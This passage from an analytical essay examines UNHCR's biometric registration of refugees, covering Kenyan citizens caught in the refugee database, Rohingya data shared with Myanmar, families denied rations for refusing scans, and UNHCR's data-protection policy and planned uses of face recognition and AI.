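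UNHCR began taking refugees' fingerprints in Kenya in 2007. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald report that the system's design included matching refugees' data against Kenyan citizens' voter registration data. But an official quoted in an investigation by The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, said in 2006 that the check would use the national registration records behind Kenya's identity cards. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch in 2009 that such cross-checks were taking place. Its spokesperson has since told The Elephant that there was no cross-matching during registration, and UNHCR had not explained the contradiction when the investigation was published.

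Such a check is meant to keep citizens off the refugee rolls. It could not work for children, because Kenyans apply for an identity card only at 18, so a child's fingerprints would not have been in the citizens' records. When someone applies for a card, the authorities also search the refugee records for the applicant's fingerprints and reject the application if they find them.

Farrah Budhul Uleh's case shows why the fingerprints mattered. Uleh, a Kenyan who uses a wheelchair, took his starving family to Dadaab in May 2009 and told UNHCR that they had fled fighting in Somalia. In October 2023 he went to collect a replacement for his Kenyan card and learned that the state had cancelled it because his fingerprints were in the refugee database. A search for his name would have found nothing, since his refugee card carried another name, Salat Dahir Aden. He got a new Kenyan card in August 2025.

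Uleh had lied, and The Elephant found that he was still drawing refugee aid in 2025. The match was correct, since he was in both databases, so more accurate scanners would not have helped him. The error came afterwards, when officials denied him a citizen's papers because his fingerprints were in the refugee records.

Without a national identity card, people could not open a bank account, work legally or pass a police checkpoint safely. One woman told Human Rights Watch that she earned all her family's money but gave it to her husband, who had an account. A man finished his studies in Nairobi but never formally graduated, because he could not rent the gown without a card. Problems with fingerprints could also delay a card. One man failed the government's vetting in 2019 because its database listed him as having "deformed fingers", according to The Elephant, and he waited until 2025 for his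 card.

### The Garissa judgment

Three of the people affected and Haki na Sheria, a local rights organisation, sued the government and UNHCR in 2021. The government replied that they had caused their own misfortune by registering falsely. In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the High Court in Garissa ruled largely in the petitioners' favour. Justice John Onyiego held that registering as a refugee does not end citizenship by birth, and that hunger had forced people to register.

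The judge gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone it had already vetted and cleared as Kenyan, and six months to start vetting the others. He declined to declare the others citizens because the court could not confer citizenship without vetting.

Progress has been slow. Haki na Sheria told The Elephant in January 2026 that the government had missed the 60-day deadline and had begun only small vetting exercises, in October 2025. *Stateless at Home* (Okata 2026) reports that Kenya's refugee commissioner said in April 2026 that the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and had 26,000 to go. Her figure is oddly low, since the petitioners had already counted more than 19,000 cleared people in two counties in 2021. Clearance also does not guarantee a card. Adan Gure told Okata that officials vetted him in 2020 and promised him a card within three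 months, but he was still waiting.

The petitioners also argued that UNHCR had breached its duty to do no harm by handing their data to the state. The judge rejected this claim for lack of proof of a specific breach. UNHCR, which has immunity from national courts, took no part in the case. Legal liability, the article's third class of harm, therefore hardly constrains the organisation that took the fingerprints. UNHCR told The Elephant that it had helped to remove at least 12,000 Kenyans from the database and had persuaded the government not to prosecute them. This help was useful but voluntary, and the people in the database had no way to demand it.

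The Kenyan state bears most of the blame for the damage, but the fingerprints contributed to it. One of the petitioners was registered by an uncle at age eight. With only a false name on a ration list, the state could hardly have linked that child to an adult applying for a card ten years later.

### Lives open to intervention

Jacobsen (2017), in *On humanitarian refugee biometrics and new forms of intervention*, describes this kind of harm more generally. She traces how UNHCR went from a few pilot projects to a policy that treats biometric registration as a "strategic decision". She argues that the resulting data make new parts of refugees' lives "intervenable", and not only for humanitarians. Once a digital record of a refugee's body exists, people who have never met her can use it to refuse her a document or stop her at a border, and she may not know why.

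The practical point depends on who can get at the data, not on the theories Jacobsen draws on, which attribute a kind of agency to material things. Her case rests on both "actual and potential" data sharing. Potential sharing is much weaker evidence of harm, but refugees did worry about it. Gianluca Iazzolino, whose research in Kenya's Kakuma camp Lepapa describes, found Somali refugees afraid that biometrics would tighten police control over their movements. The government was talking about sending them back to Somalia at the time.

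In *Making design safe for citizens* (2010), Jacobsen had already made a bolder claim about who benefits when biometrics work. She argued that the Afghan programme exposed the technology's failures, which allowed people to correct them, and linked local refugee databases to international ones. *Do no harm* develops this idea, suggesting that refugees were, in a sense, providing safety to citizens elsewhere in the form of tested technology. The article states this conditionally, however, and does not follow any particular scanner from Peshawar to an airport in Europe or America. UNHCR's claims of flawless performance were good advertising for the technology, but they may not have made anyone safer.

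### Two databases in Afghanistan

After the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, Jacobsen and Steinacker compared UNHCR's iris database with the biometric records the US military had collected in Afghanistan. UNHCR's database held well over four million images at the time, all anonymous. The military had collected biometrics from Afghans who worked with coalition forces and from people its soldiers met in the field. Its records had to identify individuals because it used them to check identities, including against a watchlist of wanted people. News reports said that the Taliban had seized some of the military's biometric devices.

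A returnee whom UNHCR's system wrongly matched could not show who she was. An Afghan who had worked for the Americans faced nearly the opposite danger, because biometrics might make it impossible to hide that work. Within days of the collapse, Jacobsen and Steinacker warned that Taliban officials might scan people at checkpoints or hospitals, and that wounded people might stay away for fear of being scanned. They concluded that neither anonymous nor identifiable data is a solution.

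They also thought that UNHCR should prepare to destroy its database. If people now fled again, the new refugees could be the same four million who had gone home. The system would recognise them all, so it would no longer distinguish an honest claim from a false one. UNHCR could delete this data because it still controlled it, but it was too late to delete the data on the captured devices.

### Whether "experiment" is still the right word

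Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald argue that biometrics have become an "established" part of aid work while keeping significant experimental features. They anticipated the reasonable objection an official might make, that UNHCR has been scanning refugees for more than twenty years and that nobody considers biometric checks at passport gates an experiment.

The label fits the early years, although one piece of Jacobsen's evidence is weaker than it looks. She writes in her summary that UNHCR described this use of the technology as "experimental iris testing", but in its October 2003 report, UNHCR used those words for a single new centre, in the Afghan city of Khost. Still, UNHCR did call the first month a test, and it boasted that this was the first field use of such technology in the world.

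Whether later systems are experimental depends on the definition. If it covers any tool with unmeasured side effects, it includes paper ration lists and is too broad to be useful. A narrower definition would cover systems for which UNHCR doesn't know how often people are wrongly refused or what happens to them afterwards. The Afghan programme met that definition for at least fifteen years, even though it had become routine. UNHCR told Lepapa that it regularly reviews the technical performance of BIMS, but it did not directly answer her questions about bias or how software bugs might have affected accuracy.

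In the Kenyan cases, fingerprint matching caused harm while working as its designers wanted, and a more mature system would have been more thorough. Uleh said that his whole family was in UNHCR's database but only three of them had trouble with their papers, so a better system might have caught the rest.

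## Consent, data sharing and power over refugees

The Kenyans whose fingerprints were in the refugee records could at least sue their own government, but refugees usually have no government to turn to and cannot take UNHCR to court.

In an interview with the University of Copenhagen just after UNHCR consulted outside experts in June 2023, Jacobsen grouped the problems by when they arise. Before enrolment, a refugee may not feel free to refuse it. While UNHCR holds her data, someone may steal it, or UNHCR may share it without her knowledge. Afterwards, it is unclear why UNHCR should keep the data. UNHCR had adopted new rules six months earlier, which deal with some of these problems better than others.

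### Whether a refugee can refuse

UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and clear indication" of agreement. But consent is only one of six grounds on which UNHCR may use personal data; others include a person's vital interests and UNHCR's own mandate. A refugee can object on "legitimate grounds relating to their particular situation", and UNHCR decides whether those grounds are sufficient.

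Loiselle writes that talk of consent "sounds hollow" if UNHCR can bypass it whenever it is inconvenient to obtain. Bypassing consent has some merit, though, because a woman with no other source of food can't freely refuse, and her signature wouldn't show that she had a choice. It is more honest for UNHCR to say that it takes fingerprints because it thinks it needs them. But then it has to show that it does need them, since its policy limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. In the interview, Jacobsen questioned whether UNHCR needs biometrics from all the millions of people it helps.

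Informed consent is hard to obtain. Loiselle borrows the term "transparency paradox" from Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum. If a clerk says, "We will use your fingerprints to give you food," the refugee understands but doesn't learn which governments and partners may see the data. A full account of that sharing would be accurate but nearly impossible to follow.

UNHCR has also fallen short on the simpler parts of data protection. Loiselle cites a 2016 OIOS audit of BIMS, which found that staff in all five country operations examined had limited knowledge of the data protection policy. UNHCR was telling refugees less than the policy required, especially about outsiders' access to their data.

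### The Rohingya registration of 2018

More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar's Rakhine State, fled to Bangladesh in 2017. In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering them, taking fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of where each family came from. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed to get food and health care. Bangladesh also sent names to Myanmar's government so that it could say who was eligible to return.

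Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports interviews with 24 of these refugees. All but one said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One man found out from his receipt, where someone had ticked "yes" to sharing without asking him. The receipts were only in English, which three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered being asked about sharing said he had felt unable to refuse because he needed the card.

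UNHCR disputes this. In its *News comment* (2021), the agency said that staff had asked refugees separately about sharing data with Myanmar, counselled them in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It also said that families who refused got the same aid as everyone else.

The 24 interviews can't show how most refugees experienced the process. Human Rights Watch also included 21 people whom Myanmar had already cleared for return, and only 12 of them had joined the lists in 2019, when Bangladesh began using UNHCR's data. But UNHCR has the best evidence, because its forms recorded each answer. It told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had consented, but not how many had refused. A reasonable number of refusals would be good evidence that people knew they could say no.

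UNHCR's public statements didn't make the Smart Card's purpose any clearer to refugees. In September 2018 one of its registration officers said on a Rohingya radio show that the card had no association with repatriation. UNHCR argues that checking who may return is different from returning anyone. That is true, but a frightened family could easily miss the distinction. UNHCR's own repatriation handbook warns against linking registration for aid with registration for return, because people may think they must sign up for one to get the other. UNHCR replied that the warning doesn't cover eligibility checks, though it accepted that some refugees might have benefited from a fuller explanation.

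It also had a serious reason for taking part. Most Rohingya have no papers proving that they come from Myanmar, and without proof they may never be able to go home. By 31 July 2026, Myanmar had verified 308,797 people, out of 828,824 names, as former residents of Rakhine, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026). This acknowledgement is useful because Myanmar denies them citizenship.

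Myanmar also says that 4,241 people on the list took part in terrorist activities. One man told Human Rights Watch that he feared a trap because he had been cleared for return but had also appeared on a Myanmar list of suspected militants.

Nobody returned under the 2018 and 2019 arrangements, and UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing. The 21 people cleared for return had nonetheless gone into hiding in other camps, afraid that Bangladesh would force them back. In DW's *Myanmar* (2026), Ronan Lee, a researcher at Loughborough University, says that safe repatriation is "simply not possible" at present. So the list's benefit and most of its danger lie in the future. It matters a great deal whether the refugees understood the question, because they would bear that danger.

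In her 2023 interview, Jacobsen said that collecting biometrics with good intentions can become harmful, for example when the data is shared with the country people had fled. She was speaking generally and did not mention Bangladesh.

### Four hundred families without rations

A second dispute in Bangladesh was over refusal to be scanned. In May 2023 UNHCR announced a compulsory update of records, including fingerprints and iris scans, in the Nayapara and Kutupalong registered camps, where many families had lived since the early 1990s. About 400 families refused.

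On 17 March 2025 UNHCR's head of operations in Cox's Bazar confirmed in a letter that people without biometric registration could not receive humanitarian assistance, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). The Diplomat's opinion piece *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025) puts the number affected at 2,000 or more and gives the refugees' reasons for not registering. They feared that the new registration would cancel the UNHCR papers they had held since 1991–92. The new cards left out the word "Rohingya", which Bangladesh does not allow on documents. The refugees also worried that their data would reach Myanmar, and said officials had first called the scans optional.

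Most of these objections concern how the record would affect the refugees' status, and UNHCR could have met some of them while still using the scanners. One community representative asked for a written statement of who would see the data, and for an annex to the card certifying that its holder was Rohingya.

UNHCR made its usual case to The Diplomat about fraud and efficiency, and added that biometrics help keep donors' confidence while money is short. In Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*, it said staff had counselled the families, reviewed their objections and found no protection risk that justified an exception. The families could still register at any time, according to UNHCR, and meanwhile kept access to shelter, schools and health facilities, but not to food distributions. Refugees told The Diplomat that clinics had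 turned people away for showing their old papers.

A list with photographs, checked by staff who know the camp, would probably have been good enough for the 2,000 people who refused. UNHCR reasonably worries that if refusing has no consequences, people who have registered twice will refuse. But these 2,000 people are less than 0.2% of the 1.13 million Rohingya enrolled in Bangladesh, and UNHCR had known many of their families for thirty years. According to Loiselle, UNHCR's 2018 guidance already allows other means of identification for people who refuse on legitimate grounds.

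Privacy International, a digital rights organisation, goes further and says that nobody should ever be denied services for deciding not to register. That seems too strong, because an agency sharing out scarce food needs some record of who is there, though that doesn't mean the record has to be biometric.

The dispute closely fits Sandvik and Jacobsen's argument. UNHCR cited "full accountability for the delivery of assistance" in explaining why these families got no food. The families held a sit-in, sent registered letters to UNHCR and local officials, and complained to four UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts that can criticise UNHCR but can't give it orders.

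### What UNHCR may share and how long it keeps it

Under the 2022 policy, UNHCR may share personal data with outsiders that give the data an "adequate level of protection". Before using data in any way likely to put people's rights at high risk, UNHCR must assess the impact. It must also tell people when a data breach puts them at high risk.

The assessments matter most because they come before any harm is done. UNHCR's 2015 policy already required one before risky transfers, but UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had done several smaller risk assessments in Bangladesh instead of a "full-fledged" one. A former senior official said the agency generally didn't carry out full assessments.

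Sharing data can also help refugees. Since 2019 UNHCR has sent the US Department of Homeland Security the biometrics of refugees it puts forward for resettlement in the United States, and refugees who want to move there would expect some checks. But Loiselle points out that the department keeps the data for 75 years, even for refugees who never move there because they withdraw or the US rejects them.

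Jacobsen said in 2023 that UNHCR kept biometric data indefinitely. UNHCR's policy allows it to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires, but sets no maximum period and permits longer retention for archives, research, long-term protection and "accountability of UNHCR's actions". The accountability exception has some merit, because a refugee wrongly refused aid may need the old record to prove it. But it also allows UNHCR to keep her fingerprints after she no longer needs its help.

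### What a refugee can do about a harmful record

The 2022 policy gives refugees the right to see their data, to have errors corrected and, in some cases, to have data deleted. A refugee who wants to use these rights has to go through several stages:

1. She asks the official in charge of the data, often the head of the country office. The official may refuse for several reasons, including UNHCR's "overriding operational needs and priorities", but must do so in writing.
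2. She complains to the same official.
3. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, or none comes, she asks a Personal Data Protection Review Committee for redress. The High Commissioner appoints its members, at least one of them from outside UNHCR.
4. The committee makes a recommendation, and the High Commissioner decides.

If she wins, UNHCR can correct or delete the record, stop using it, give her information or a copy, or apologise in writing. The policy rules out financial compensation, so these remedies offer little to a family that went without food for months because of a wrong record.

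This is still better than what came before. According to Loiselle, the main route used to be the Inspector General's Office, which investigates staff for misconduct. It could discipline an official but could not order UNHCR to repair the harm, and a wrong record often involves no misconduct.

The committee was due to start hearing refugees' cases by the end of 2023. UNHCR's undated *Data protection* page describes the committee's work as beginning "once established". Donors and website users can file data requests through an online form, while UNHCR's *Personal data request form* directs refugees to their country office. A refugee with a complaint about that office is therefore sent back to it, though this may be because staff have to make sure they are giving a file to the right person.

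UNHCR's immunity prevents refugees from taking it to court. This immunity rests on the UN Charter and a 1946 convention, and lawyers generally read it as absolute. It protects UNHCR from hostile governments, which could otherwise use their courts to punish the agency for sheltering their opponents. The immunity would be easier to defend if refugees could take their complaints to an independent body instead. *Doing refugee right(s) with technologies?* argues more broadly that treating UNHCR and emergencies as legally "exceptional" permits data practices that the law would otherwise forbid, and leaves refugees' digital rights optional.

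The policy also covers only data that UNHCR uses or that others use on its behalf, a limit that even a perfect committee could not remove. Myanmar would still have its copy of a Rohingya man's thumbprint if UNHCR deleted its own.

Jacobsen gives UNHCR credit for its reforms. In the 2023 interview she said that a lot had happened since the agency first used biometrics, and pointed to technical safeguards and to enrolment policies that paid much more attention to protecting data. She described the consultation as one of many such initiatives. The ten experts' advice is not binding.

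### Extraction and empire

Sandvik (2023) places these problems in a wider theory of digital aid in *Humanitarian Extractivism*, arguing that aid organisations extract data from people in crisis and that this shifts power towards states, companies and the aid organisations themselves. People increasingly need a digital identity to get help, and their data accumulates in enormous databases, which she calls a "centralisation of vulnerability". One cyber-attack or error can expose millions of people, whereas the theft of a camp's card index would have exposed only the people in that camp.

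The word "extractivism" comes from mining, and the comparison is imperfect because a refugee keeps her fingerprints after the scan and usually gets food or papers in return. She does lose control over who uses the prints. In Bangladesh, Sandvik's claim clearly holds for states, which gained a detailed list of people who had fled, and for UNHCR, which could make food depend on a scan. The evidence is weaker for companies. UNHCR buys scanners from firms such as Thales and IriTech, but selling a scanner doesn't by itself give a company power over the people scanned.

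Andrea Düchting, of the Centre for Humanitarian Action, reviewed Sandvik's book favourably, calling it an "invitation to dialogue". She writes that Sandvik "competently navigates" a fast-changing subject and keeps people at the centre. The examples she cites from it, including a 2022 data incident at the ICRC and a UNICEF competition for wearable devices, come from outside UNHCR. The book's theory covers the whole aid sector, so applying it to any one agency requires separate evidence.

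Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism* (2025) discusses many of the same issues but places them in a longer history. Jillian York (2026), in *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*, explains that Madianou sees digital aid as a continuation of colonial relations, in which camps are used to test surveillance technology. Sandvik's account is easier to test, because one can ask who holds the data and what they can do with it, but Madianou's better explains why nobody thought to ask the refugees first.

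York admires the book but finds that it gives more attention to domination than to resistance, which appears late and is underdeveloped. Madianou's examples of resistance are mostly quiet, such as workarounds and small acts of non-compliance. The 400 families in Bangladesh refused openly and lost their rations as a result.

### Faces, AI and fewer staff

UNHCR reports that its funds fell by $1.246 billion in 2025 and that by January 2026 it had cut 6,600 posts, more than a third of its workforce. Consent depends on staff to explain the form, listen to objections and look into complaints, and those who remain will be tempted to skip all three.

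Biometric Update reports that, besides using face recognition for remote checks on families, UNHCR plans to put face data on printed cards, perhaps in a QR code. A phone could then compare the holder's face with the card, even offline. This could improve privacy, since checking a person against her own card doesn't require a central database.

But UNHCR may also use faces to find duplicates across aid registries, and it wants biometrics to help refugees join national identity systems, as in Ethiopia. Those uses need large shared databases, which would increase the concentration that worries Sandvik. A face is also easier to capture without consent than an iris or a fingerprint, because a camera can photograph one from across a street.

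Compressing a face image to fit in a QR code makes face matching less accurate. Innovatrics, which sells such software, tested its own algorithm on identity-card photographs and found that it wrongly rejected 1.66% of genuine matches before compression and up to 3.61% after. At the higher rate, about 36 in every thousand genuine users would need another way to prove who they were.

In July 2026 UNHCR (2026) described how it uses AI. An internal assistant called SHAPE searches UNHCR's documents and helped draft its strategy for Bangladesh, with people checking the data and the results. Hiroshi Miyauchi, a protection officer who worked on the strategy, said this left more time to sit with refugees and test assumptions. UNHCR is also developing an online portal, the Digital Gateway, where an AI assistant would guide refugees through registration and services. Biometric Update lists "Gateways"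 among the tools that currently have no funding.

None of the uses of AI that UNHCR describes involves deciding who is a refugee or who gets food. The agency warns of invented facts, bias and leaks that could endanger lives. Its 2022 policy restricts harmful decisions made without human review, but UNHCR can lift the restriction through its own rules. Probably the more immediate, if more mundane, risk is that a refugee whose record is wrong will have to explain the error to a chatbot, with nobody left in the office who can correct it.

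UNHCR also hopes that AI will predict conflicts and displacement, so that supplies can be in place before people arrive. A neighbouring government could use the same forecast to close its border before they reach it.

### When a state holds the register

UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* lists moving to government-led registration among the year's priorities. Kenya's government took over registration in 2016 and Iraq's has also done so, while in Malaysia registration stopped. A new arrival without any record has no data for anyone to misuse, but she also has nothing to show a policeman who wants to deport her.

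State control could make the register more accountable, because a government doesn't have the kind of immunity in its own courts that UNHCR has. Loiselle describes how citizens in India, Mauritius, Kenya and Jamaica challenged national biometric identity systems in court. Courts in the first three countries let the systems stand but limited what the state could collect, who could see it or how long it could keep it. Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down the fourth system. The Garissa judgment likewise bound the Kenyan government but not UNHCR.

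However, those petitioners were citizens or claimed to be. Loiselle notes that foreigners generally have weaker data protection rights than citizens, and a refugee may be afraid to sue the government that lets her stay. Unlike UNHCR, that government can also arrest and deport her. Bangladesh has not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention, though customary law still forbids it to send refugees back to danger.

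UNHCR has the most influence before it shares data or provides technical help. It could make both conditional on a right to appeal, a deletion date and a ban on passing records to the country of origin, and it could publish the terms. A host government might refuse, and UNHCR would then have to choose between a register without these safeguards and no register. In Bangladesh, UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it couldn't release its data-sharing agreement without the government's permission, so the Rohingya could not read the terms on which it had shared their fingerprints.
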